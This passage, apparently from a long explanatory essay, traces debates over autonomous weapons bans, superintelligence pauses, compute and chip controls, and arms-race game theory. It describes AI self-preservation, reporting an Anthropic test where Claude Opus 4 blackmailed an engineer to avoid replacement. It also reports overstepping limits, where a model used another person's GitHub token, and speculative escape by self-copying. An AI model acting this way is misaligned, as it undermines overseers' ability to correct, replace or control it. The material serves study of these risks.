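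LeCun has often replied that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly thinks that people who imagine machines deposing their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book, Russell answers that it does not matter whether anyone builds these drives in, because the machine will acquire them as subgoals. The coffee machine example supports this answer, because the machine's objective doesn't include survival.

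In an online argument with Russell the same year, LeCun made a better objection. He thought people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He also argued that engineers could add terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour, much as societies add laws. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch would be enough, because disabling it would then be worth 0.89, less than the 0.95 for leaving it alone.

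Russell replies that such repairs cover only what the designers thought of. A machine that lost points for touching its switch might lock the kitchen door instead. In the book, he imagines telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, which it does at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through the traffic. After enough corrections, the car drives roughly like a skilled person. Engineers can use simulators and millions of test miles to find what they forgot. But with superintelligent systems that can affect the whole world, Russell writes, "there are no simulators and no do-overs".

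During the online argument, LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook, which had stopped choosing posts simply to maximise clicks. LeCun saw this as the ordinary correction of a bad objective, while Russell thought it proved that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. Both descriptions are fair. Their real disagreement is about whether people will still be able to make repairs after the first serious mistake. Russell doubts it, and says that people could no more "just switch off" a superintelligent machine than they could beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by "just" putting stones on the right squares.

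His argument applies only to machines that plan ahead to achieve a definite objective, which limits its relevance to the systems of 2023. A chatbot that answers a question and then stops has little reason to protect its off switch. LeCun pointed out in 2019 that AI systems pursued their objectives only during training, and afterwards carried out their tasks without regard to them. The weapons campaigners never needed to assume anything about a drone's goals, because a drone with none can still kill whoever matches its criteria.

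### Russell's remedy

Russell wants to stop giving machines fixed objectives, rather than build better safeguards around those objectives. Quanta Magazine (2020) lists his three principles: a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them ultimately from how people behave.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper that Russell co-wrote, explains mathematically why the uncertainty matters. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that it thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that the plan is worth −10, and that the person knows which. The robot's expected results are:

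- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- let the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the person, who will stop the plan only if it is bad. The robot would gain nothing by asking if it were certain that its plan was good, as the coffee machine is certain that it should fetch the coffee.

The result depends on the person choosing well, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot cannot always trust people to be rational. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e. Once they are wrong more than 40% of the time, this falls below 2, which is what the robot gets by ignoring them.

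The two meanings of control are most alike here. Article 36 worried about a person who presses a button without understanding the situation. The robot in the off-switch game would have no reason to obey such a person. *The Off-Switch Game* makes the same point by comparing a human who presses the switch with lightning that happens to hit it. Only the human's action gives the robot evidence about whether its plan was good.

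But the robot obeys because it expects the person to know better. This gives people much less control than the "absolute power" Russell wants them to keep, and they might lose it if the robot came to understand the world much better than they did.

### Bengio's change of emphasis in 2023

When Bengio signed the pause letter, he was worried mainly about human misuse, and he denied that the letter claimed GPT-4 would become autonomous. He did say nobody could guarantee that there would never be autonomous systems whose behaviour "deviate[s] from human goals and values". But he thought long-term risks became more uncertain the further away they were, while harm to people alive today was more tangible.

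By May, Bengio had written a whole post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, about the danger he had mentioned only briefly that spring. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Because the definition does not depend on intent, it includes both an AI that obeys a genocidal owner and one that causes a catastrophe its owner never wanted. It would also include the militia leader's swarm if the swarm were large enough. The term therefore covers failures of both kinds of control, and only Bengio's scenarios show which kind he has in mind.

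He began with the genocidal owner, which he called the simplest scenario to understand and thought was reason enough for governments to invest massively in prevention. He then described cases in which nobody wants a catastrophe. For example, an AI asked to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the population, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm and people were the main obstacle. An army might also tell an AI to destroy an enemy's computer systems. The AI might decide that it needs more data and experience to do this well, and treat the enemy population as an obstacle.

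The army in Bengio's example resembles those that concerned the weapons campaign, but its AI doesn't have to be a weapon that selects human targets. Someone could authorise the cyberattack after careful thought and still lose control of what followed. Bengio admitted that this process was not as "simple and clear" as the one by which people become bad actors.

He also described a failure known as wireheading. The name comes from an experiment in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and eventually dies because it stops eating and drinking. An AI that found a way to give itself its reward might likewise do anything to keep the reward coming and ignore what people had asked for, whereas Russell's coffee machine still tries to deliver the coffee.

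Bengio answered the objection that chatbots have no goals by pointing to Auto-GPT, a program that used ChatGPT to pursue goals on its own. He agreed that language models had little or no agency in 2023, but thought people could easily add some. He would prefer machines to have no goals, whereas Russell wants them to be unsure of their goals. The safest AI Bengio could imagine would have no agency and would only try to understand the world. But in the FAQ he published in June 2023, he warned that someone could build an agent around even that system.

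The FAQ also has a longer answer to people who would simply unplug a dangerous AI. The system might gain power too quickly or without anyone noticing, and it could copy itself to other computers. People who depended on it might also resist unplugging it, which would be a problem even if the AI had no interest in its own survival.

Bengio also changed how he treated uncertainty. After signing the pause letter, he had said that long-term dangers should be weighed against more tangible harms because they were uncertain. In June, he distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain" and argued that people should study a plausible scenario, such as rogue AI, rather than dismiss it because its details are unclear. He still cared about present harms, but he now expected human-level AI sooner, which made the long-term dangers more immediate.

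Bengio still wanted to ban killer robots, and in the May post he added that rogue AIs could use weapons people had built.

### Evidence from the laboratories

In 2023 the argument about resistance to correction was mostly theoretical. Since then, AI companies have published examples of models acting against instructions or against what their users plainly wanted. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4 described a test involving a fictional company. The model learned from emails that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

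A month later, Anthropic reported that models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail in similar tests. Explicitly telling the models not to do this made it less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and said they knew of no such case in real use.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a less dramatic example from the company's own use. The model was working on a task on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but was not logged in. It searched for an access token, found one that it identified as someone else's, and used it instead of asking the user to log in. This is closer to the coffee machine example than the blackmail is, because the model had an ordinary task and removed an obstacle that its user might have wanted it to respect.

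People did not lose control in any of these cases, since they could read what the model had done and stop it. The cases also don't prove that Russell's explanation is right. A language model might blackmail an engineer because it has worked out that it needs to survive, or because its training data is full of stories in which a threatened AI fights back. If the second explanation is right, the behavior is still alarming, but making the model less certain of its objective might not prevent it.

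### The claim that machines should never decide to kill

Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it makes no mistakes and attacks only lawful targets. They often say that such a killing violates human dignity, because it leaves the decision to something that cannot understand what a human life is worth.

The argument has some basis in law. Russell's essay for Issues in Science and Technology cites the Martens Clause, a part of the laws of war that protects people in cases no treaty covers, based on "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". In 2019 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Some people who might have been expected to disagree also supported the argument. Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms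 company BAE Systems, said in 2016 that leaving the decision to kill to machines was "fundamentally wrong". General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of that decision.

The dignity argument faces an obvious difficulty, because war already kills people impersonally. Gunners may never have seen or thought about a soldier who dies in their artillery barrage, and it is not clear that this death respects his dignity more than death by drone. A defender of the argument can answer that a person chose to fire and can be held responsible. But supporters of autonomous weapons say the same of whoever launches them, who could face charges of criminal intent or negligence. If they are right, the dignity argument has to rest on the conviction that people should make the decision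 to kill. Many people share that conviction, but it is hard to persuade those who don't.

The pause letter uses similar language about delegating decisions. After asking whether to automate all jobs and develop minds that might replace humanity, the signers wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line Fortune (2023) quoted in part when the letter came out. However, they objected to unelected tech leaders making the decision, not to a machine making it. Their objection would be met if an elected government decided to build such minds after a public debate, whereas someone who believes that machines must never decide to kill would still object after a vote.

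The question in the Future of Life Institute's letter about automating all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", is closer to the dignity argument, because people could lose something valuable even if machines did those jobs perfectly. But the signers did not develop the point, and elsewhere in the letter they accepted that developers may build powerful systems once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. People who accept the dignity argument would object to a killing machine however good its results were.

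The extinction statement contains nothing like this argument. Its signers did not have to agree about what machines may decide, because almost everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible. Bengio came closer in his May post, where he concluded a discussion of how to balance risks and values by writing that these were choices "for humanity to make, not AI". But he was speaking for himself, and about the future of society rather than the decision to kill.

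FLI has since made the connection to dignity more explicit. It presents its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 as a choice between replacing people in ever more roles and developing trustworthy AI that "protects dignity and liberty". The concern is still what people should keep for themselves, which now includes work and political power.

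## What would be banned, what it would cost and how it would be checked

A government that accepts every warning about autonomous weapons or superintelligence may still have good reasons not to sign a ban. It needs to know which machines the ban covers, whether it can do without them, and how it would catch other countries cheating. The weapons campaigners had plausible answers for small armed drones, though not for every autonomous weapon. Only one of those answers, controlling hardware rather than software, carried over to general-purpose AI in roughly its original form.

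### Defining an autonomous weapon

For years, Britain said it had no intention of building weapons that operate without human intervention, yet it also opposed a treaty to ban them. Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that he could explain this only by how Britain defined its terms. The United Nations and the United States both defined autonomous weapons, roughly, as those that can locate, select and attack human targets on their own. The British definition required a machine to be able to accept "higher-level intent", and the government called almost everything else "automated". A drone that hunts people by following identifiable rules would not count as autonomous. In 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, could therefore tell AI researchers that fully autonomous systems did not exist yet, and that it was "too soon to ban something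 we simply cannot define".

Russell thought Britain's definition would be hard to repair in negotiations. It demanded something like human intelligence, so Britain was giving up only weapons that might never exist. Diplomats who start with a broad definition can add conditions and ban only the autonomous weapons that meet them. They can't do this if they start with a definition like Britain's, because they have "already defined the empty set".

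The broad definition also has borderline cases, because autonomy is "a matter of degree", according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for several hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. It would count as autonomous under the weapons letter's definition, which mentions only "targets", but not under the one Russell gave the Lords, which specifies human targets.

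### The 400-gram rule

The group that met at Tegmark's house in 2019 considered a ban on autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload, which an inspector could check with a set of scales. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell compares this to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ordnance under 400 grams. Countries have more or less kept to that limit ever since. Russian diplomats had called the meeting that produced the declaration after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside its victim, because they feared an arms race in such inhumane weapons.

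Weight is much easier to measure than autonomy, and it is a reasonable guide to the danger that worried Russell most. He imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive. A million of them would fit in a shipping container. A minimum weight would ban these but let the major powers keep larger autonomous weapons, so none of those powers would have to fear a strategic surprise.

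If negotiators had copied the old figure and set the minimum payload at 400 grams, the rule would ban the shoe-polish drone and the kind of massacre shown in *Slaughterbots*. It would still allow the Turkish Kargu-2, which carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive, even though Kargu drones appear in the UN report on Libya, which describes the best-known real case of autonomous killing.

Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing but far from ideal. Countries would in effect accept that machines can decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pushing against the limit, and a black market would probably emerge. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. Armies may not use in war even the irritant chemicals that many countries allow their police to use. A weight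 limit is not morally simple in this way, because nobody sees a moral difference between a weapon carrying 399 grams of explosive and one carrying 401. The compromise fits Russell's argument about mass destruction very well, but it offers almost nothing to people who object to machines deciding to kill.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

Software has no weight, so the pause letter needed another measure. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested the total amount of computation used to train a system, which most researchers considered a good proxy for its power. A pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Like a weight limit, this would use a measurable quantity to stand in for a danger that people can't measure.

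But the proxy gets out of date, because AI developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, whereas three grams of explosive will do about as much damage in ten years as they do now. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and presented their draft treaty at the 2026 conference of the association that Russell heads. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

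If the trend continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need far fewer in five years:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

If more efficient training brought the computation needed for a system below the lower limit, anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits or stop the research that makes training more efficient, and Scher and colleagues would restrict the research. Their upper limit is already strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about four times the computation allowed.

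Bengio doubted that regulators had to know exactly what they were regulating. An imaginary sceptic in his FAQ asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio replies that people proposed controls on atomic power as early as the 1910s, and that the international rules on biological agents do not depend on which pathogen someone uses. A month later, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) urged the US Senate to consider banning powerful AI systems "that are not convincingly safe", a test that depends less on the type of system than on whether its developer has shown it to be safe.

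### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The introduction to the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the same institute, sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". MIRI's Malo Bourgon told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he didn't think there was one standard definition. His own requires a system to beat every human at every cognitive task, and probably all humans combined. A system could meet the loosest of these definitions years before any system meets the strictest.

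The signers disagree about whether they asked for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He had defended the pause letter similarly in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*, saying that it did not ban research and would let regulation catch up. Both readings of the 2025 statement are possible, because a safety rule that prohibits development until certain conditions are met works as a ban if developers can't meet them.

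Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the definition is the main problem. He debated Tegmark in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast episode that followed the statement. Ball argued that a ban needs a law, and that a law defining superintelligence would end up prohibiting things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the open problems in mathematics, greatly accelerated science, and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks that worried Tegmark.

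Russell now calls AI "clearly superintelligent" in mathematics, so part of Ball's example has come true early. This gives Ball some support, because machines have surpassed people in one field without anyone losing control of them. But it also suggests there may be less time left to agree on a definition.

According to the blogger Zvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Tegmark had first answered Ball by pointing out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. In the debate, Tegmark went further and said the law would not have to define superintelligence at all. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration would decide which harms were unacceptable, and companies would have to show independent experts that the risk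 was small enough. He gave the example of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A law banning only drugs with that effect would not have stopped one that caused babies to be born without kidneys.

Ball answered that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for evidence about a plane's parts, such as the composition of the turbine blades, rather than proof that it will never crash. He did not see what the equivalent evidence would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use the regulator against it, for instance by demanding proof that a model would not cause job losses. Since researchers cannot test the safety of superintelligence without building at least large parts of it, he feared a ban would give one officially approved group a monopoly.

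Tegmark's proposal avoids putting a definition in the statute, but the regulator would still have to decide which systems need approval and what counts as good evidence. Drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, but nobody has an equally trusted test for whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

### What researchers would give up

In 2015, AI researchers could support a ban without giving up anything they wanted. The weapons letter on the Future of Life Institute website compares these researchers with chemists and biologists, who broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Chemistry did not suffer when countries prohibited chemical weapons, and the signers expected a ban to benefit AI by sparing it a public backlash. In GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), Russell wanted AI resources used to improve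 people's lives through driverless cars and personal assistants.

Russell still thought in 2023 that researchers would lose little from a ban. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the most talented would not work on autonomous weapons anyway. He said those in California were reluctant to write algorithms that decide to kill people, but did not object to defence work in general.

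Armies could lose much more from a ban. Russell said that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, it would be "military suicide" for Britain to renounce them while insisting that its enemies be allowed to have them. He also argued that the advantages cancel out when both sides have the weapons, which people forget when they promise to keep "our soldiers" out of harm's way. So each side might give up very little under a ban that everyone obeyed, but a country that obeyed it alone could lose a war.

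The pause letter called for a halt to training better large language models, which by then powered the most advanced personal assistants. This would have required far more of researchers than a ban on autonomous weapons. Chemists who opposed nerve gas were not a useful precedent, because nobody had asked them to stop doing chemistry.

The Future of Life Institute offered a different precedent in its FAQ. In the 1970s, biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because they worried about safety. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, leading scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and designed rules for the rest. According to the institute, this led to huge progress in biotechnology. This comparison is much closer, since the biologists had interrupted work they wanted to do. Still, progress after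 a pause is weak evidence that the pause helped, and those biologists expected to resume their work fairly soon, whereas the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades.

Supporters of the pause also needed a new argument about AI's benefits. The letter's signers looked forward to a long "AI summer", in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. In his FAQ, Bengio argued that specialised AI could provide "immense services" with much less danger, because it has no general understanding of people or the world, and he wanted to speed up its socially useful applications. By 2025 this argument had become central to the campaign. Hardin writes that leading figures want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, and quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

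Supporters of a ban argued in 2015 that it would protect AI's benefits. The later argument, that people can have most of the benefits without the systems that would be banned, is harder to establish. The system Ball imagines is valuable because it works across many fields and can speed up research itself, and a collection of narrow tools might not do the same. He expects strict regulation to prevent "a lot of wonderful possibilities".

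Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean losing beneficial capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up America's technological lead. They think it is worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their case therefore depends on an estimate of the risk, and a reader who puts it at one in a million has little reason to accept these losses. The signers of the weapons letter never had to ask other researchers for that kind of sacrifice.

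In 2015 the signers wanted to prevent a public backlash against AI, but the 2025 statement makes public support a condition for developing superintelligence. A poll that accompanied it found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the second figure, because people who don't support unregulated development may want anything from modest safety tests to a complete ban, or have no opinion.

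### Checking a drone factory

A drone that needs a pilot and one that does not may differ only in their software. The chairman of the Lords committee asked Russell how inspectors could tell them apart, and Russell agreed that it would be difficult. Even if inspectors approved the code, the owner could reprogram every drone after they left. Russell also thought it "probably futile" to try to stop the software from spreading, because much of what a weapon needs was already publicly available.

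He proposed to ban physical autonomous weapons and regulate the design of the piloted weapons that remained legal. Each piloted weapon would need an air gap, in this case a physical separation between the onboard computer and the firing circuits, so that no software update could enable the computer to fire. Inspectors would also compare the number of drones with the number of piloting stations. A country with 100,000 supposedly piloted drones but stations for only 500 would have to explain the difference. Further rules, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, would stop manufacturers from diverting civilian parts into large-scale weapons production.

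The treaty would have to prevent mass production, which is hard to hide, but the checks would not have to catch every violator. Russell pointed out that Islamic State had converted civilian drones into weapons, but he did not think it could have set up a factory to make millions. A group with a few dozen converted drones would gain little from autonomy.

The war in Ukraine has made it harder to win support for the air gap. Armies there want autonomous drones because they can finish an attack after jamming has cut the pilot's signal, but a drone with an air gap would still need that signal to fire.

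### From drones to chips

In his Maclean's essay, Bengio wrote that nuclear weapons are easier to check than AI weapons, which can move around "easily, silently and cheaply". But building AI systems required large numbers of graphics processing units, the specialised chips that do the calculations, and he suggested that organisations should have to apply to use them. In slides for a later talk, he wrote that international cooperation "won't work without compliance verifiability" and went on to discuss hardware.

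Others in the campaign agree. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* treats hardware as a core tool for governing powerful AI because software spreads easily and costs almost nothing to copy. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that international regulators could intervene mainly through specialised chips. He suggested listing the kinds of AI that people may run on these chips and tracking the chips' locations in case governments needed to recall them.

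This applies Russell's reasoning about drones to data centres. But while an autonomous weapon is illegal wherever an inspector finds it, a chip can train a forbidden system one day and run a legal chatbot the next, so inspectors need to know what each chip is doing as well as how many there are. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access. They would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a limit of about eight. It argues that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous.

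In 2026 Russell proposed building an unremovable lock into chips, Daily Baltic reported. This would go further than Bengio's licences, which would control who can train a powerful model but would do little about one that people have already downloaded. The lock could, in principle, stop such a model from running. Russell also wants a cryptographic shutdown code for AI agents that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or erase by copying itself. He says this would be difficult to build but necessary.

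A lock on new chips would not restrict the ones people already own. Manufacturers might add controls to some of these through firmware, the basic software that operates a chip, but Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline the update. Governments would have to find the existing chips, and China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for the whole approach. The book's website concedes that AI will not need enormous computing power forever. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research into better algorithms instead, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They think governments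 could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ fears that this would lead to a society in which everyone wears a camera and the government monitors every keyboard. Bengio replies that democracies already regulate weapons and monitor large flows of money without becoming police states. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their treaty, but think that superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would be a greater threat to freedom.

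A treaty on superintelligence would also have to be much stricter than one on drones. A workshop that inspectors miss might produce a hundred autonomous drones, but a developer whose training run they miss can copy the resulting superintelligent system at almost no cost, or lose control of it. Bengio expects secret projects to have less money and fewer leading scientists than legal ones, which would slow them down. But he does not expect treaties to stop them all, and wants an international organisation to design a safe superhuman AI that could help protect people from a rogue one.

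## The arms race, and whether a weapons treaty would be practice for governing AI

Inspectors have nothing to check until rivals agree to accept limits, and each rival has a reason to refuse. The weapons letter warned of a race between states, while the pause letter described an "out-of-control" race between AI companies.

The first was a literal arms race, in which states would compete to win wars. The race in the pause letter was between companies competing for customers, investors and staff. In principle it was easier to stop, at least while most of the leading laboratories were American, because a government can order every company on its territory to stop, but nobody can give that order to the United States, Russia and China.

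### What the races have in common

In the illustration below, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to build a technology or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by building no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

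Russell described both races in roughly these terms. He said it would be "military suicide" for a country to give up decisive weapons on its own, and that AI bosses who slowed down would "just get replaced."

A treaty is meant to move both players from 1 to 3. Aguirre, the FLI co-founder who estimated the cost of a massacre by drone, stressed in 2020 that no serious campaigner wanted one side to disarm alone. A reader objected that the campaign mostly reached people in the United States and other liberal democracies, so it might make the weapons shameful on one side only. The reader added that a country has to be willing to build a weapon to deter a rival from building one. Aguirre replied that a country can hardly negotiate a ban on something it is unwilling to give up. These points are compatible, since A needs B to believe that A will stop if B stops and build if B builds.

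The table fits companies less well. Two laboratories that both build may both make a great deal of money, so they might prefer the race to a pause. Much of the harm would fall on people who are not players, such as workers who lose their jobs. A government would then have to impose a pause, because the companies would have no reason to agree to one. Companies face the same dilemma as states only if their owners expect the race to hurt them too.

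### When the winner loses too

A player who builds alone gets the best result in the table, which makes sense for a weapon that obeys its owner but less sense for a large nuclear arsenal. Aguirre pointed out that even if a country's first strike somehow destroyed every enemy weapon, its own people would starve in the nuclear winter that followed, because smoke from burning cities would block the sunlight that crops need.

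Tegmark makes a similar claim about superintelligence. He calls the competition to build it a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because everybody loses if anybody's system escapes control. On this view, each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building it, whatever it thinks of its rivals.

To see how much this changes, suppose there is a 20% chance of losing control whenever at least one player builds, and that a loss of control costs each player 10. Everything else stays the same. If A builds alone, its expected result is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2. A's results are now:

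| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | −2 |
| A builds | 1.2 | −1.2 |

If A trusts B to hold back, A now does best by holding back too, so nobody has to punish cheating. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the risk of losing control is above one in 14, or about 7%.

But if A expects B to build, A still does slightly better by building too, because the danger exists either way and building gives A a share of the prize. So Tegmark's claim doesn't end the race by itself, but it would make a pause much easier to keep once both sides had started one.

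The result changes again if competition makes people careless and the risk rises to 30% when both players build. Joining the race is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, which is worse than the −2 that A gets by standing aside. On those numbers, a country should stop even if its rival does not. That policy would be hard to defend in an election, because the rival would still have an 80% chance of winning safely.

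The outcome depends on what the governments believe about the risk. A government that puts the risk at 1% expects a payoff of 3.86 from building alone, and is back in the prisoner's dilemma. Both governments have to be worried, and each has to know that the other is. The weapons campaigners could not use this argument for most drones, because an army that buys a million drones normally expects them to do what it wants.

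### Would China stop?

Opponents of a pause often say that China would carry on, so the United States would only give up its lead. If they are right, A holds back while B builds, which is the worst result for A in both tables. Supporters of a pause answer that Chinese leaders do not want to lose control of their country to a machine any more than American leaders do.

Recent diplomacy gives some support to both sides. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". They met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to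 remain under human control.

None of this proves that China would stop. Xi can call for human control without giving anything up until someone asks to inspect a Chinese data centre, and a country that thinks it is behind has more to gain from a pause than the country in the lead. But people who raise the objection usually assume that America is more willing than China, and in Shenzhen the American president resisted rules.

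The two leaders did agree about weapons in general terms. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is weaker than it sounds, because a person can be "involved" without having what Article 36 would call meaningful control.

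### Aguirre's escalation argument

Aguirre thought that an arms race in autonomous weapons could start a nuclear war by accident. An army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but predictability is a weakness against other autonomous weapons, because an enemy can learn the pattern and exploit it. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons more flexible and faster. Two swarms might then react to each other in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to step in. An army that slowed its weapons to let people intervene would be at a disadvantage.

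Scharre had dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction, but he was worried too. His dissertation, which Aguirre cited, concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability because the weapons might kill people unintentionally.

One reader disputed that predictable systems are easier to exploit. In computer security, attackers often get in through behaviour that the designers did not understand, so a well-understood system is usually safer. This is a good point about software, but it is less convincing about dogfights, because a pilot who always turns left is easy to shoot down.

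Aguirre then asked whether the risk of escalation might be worth taking, since machines could die in place of soldiers. Suppose that N soldiers would be expected to die in a war fought by people, and that machines would reduce this number to zero. Let M be the number of deaths in a nuclear war, p₁ the probability that a war fought by people leads to one, and p₂ the probability that a war fought by machines does. The expected deaths are:

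- with human soldiers: N + p₁M
- with autonomous weapons: p₂M

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra deaths that autonomous weapons would cause:

(p₂ − p₁)M − N

This is positive, and the exchange is bad, when p₂ − p₁ is greater than N/M. If 50,000 soldiers would have died and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the threshold is 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.005%. Autonomous weapons would cause more expected deaths than they prevented if they raised the probability of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000.

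Aguirre printed the difference as (p₂ − p₁)(M − N), which does not follow from his two expressions. His version is positive for any increase in risk, so it has no threshold. It also gives zero when the risk stays the same, although in that case the machines would save all 50,000 soldiers. The mistake hardly affects his conclusion, because the correct threshold is very low.

A reader much more favourable to autonomous weapons supplied different figures. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. With the reader's middle estimate of 4 billion deaths in a nuclear war, the threshold would be about 0.016%, or one chance in 6,000. That is still very low, and the reader accepted that the effect on nuclear war probably matters more than the soldiers saved.

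But the reader was not convinced that autonomous weapons would make nuclear war more likely. If the first clash in a crisis destroys only machines, there are no dead soldiers to avenge, and governments may find it easier to back down. By the same formula, if autonomous weapons lowered the probability of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, they would save 50,000 expected lives in addition to the soldiers. Aguirre's calculation gives a good reason to study escalation before counting the soldiers saved, but it does not show whether the weapons make escalation more likely. He and the reader agreed that people have been bad at predicting the effects of new military technology, and Aguirre took this as a reason for caution.

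The argument applies only when both sides have armed machines, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot. But supporters of a pause on general-purpose AI reason in a similar way, weighing a modest probability of an enormous loss against benefits that are much more certain. As with Aguirre's argument, nobody can measure the probability.

### The "dry-run" argument

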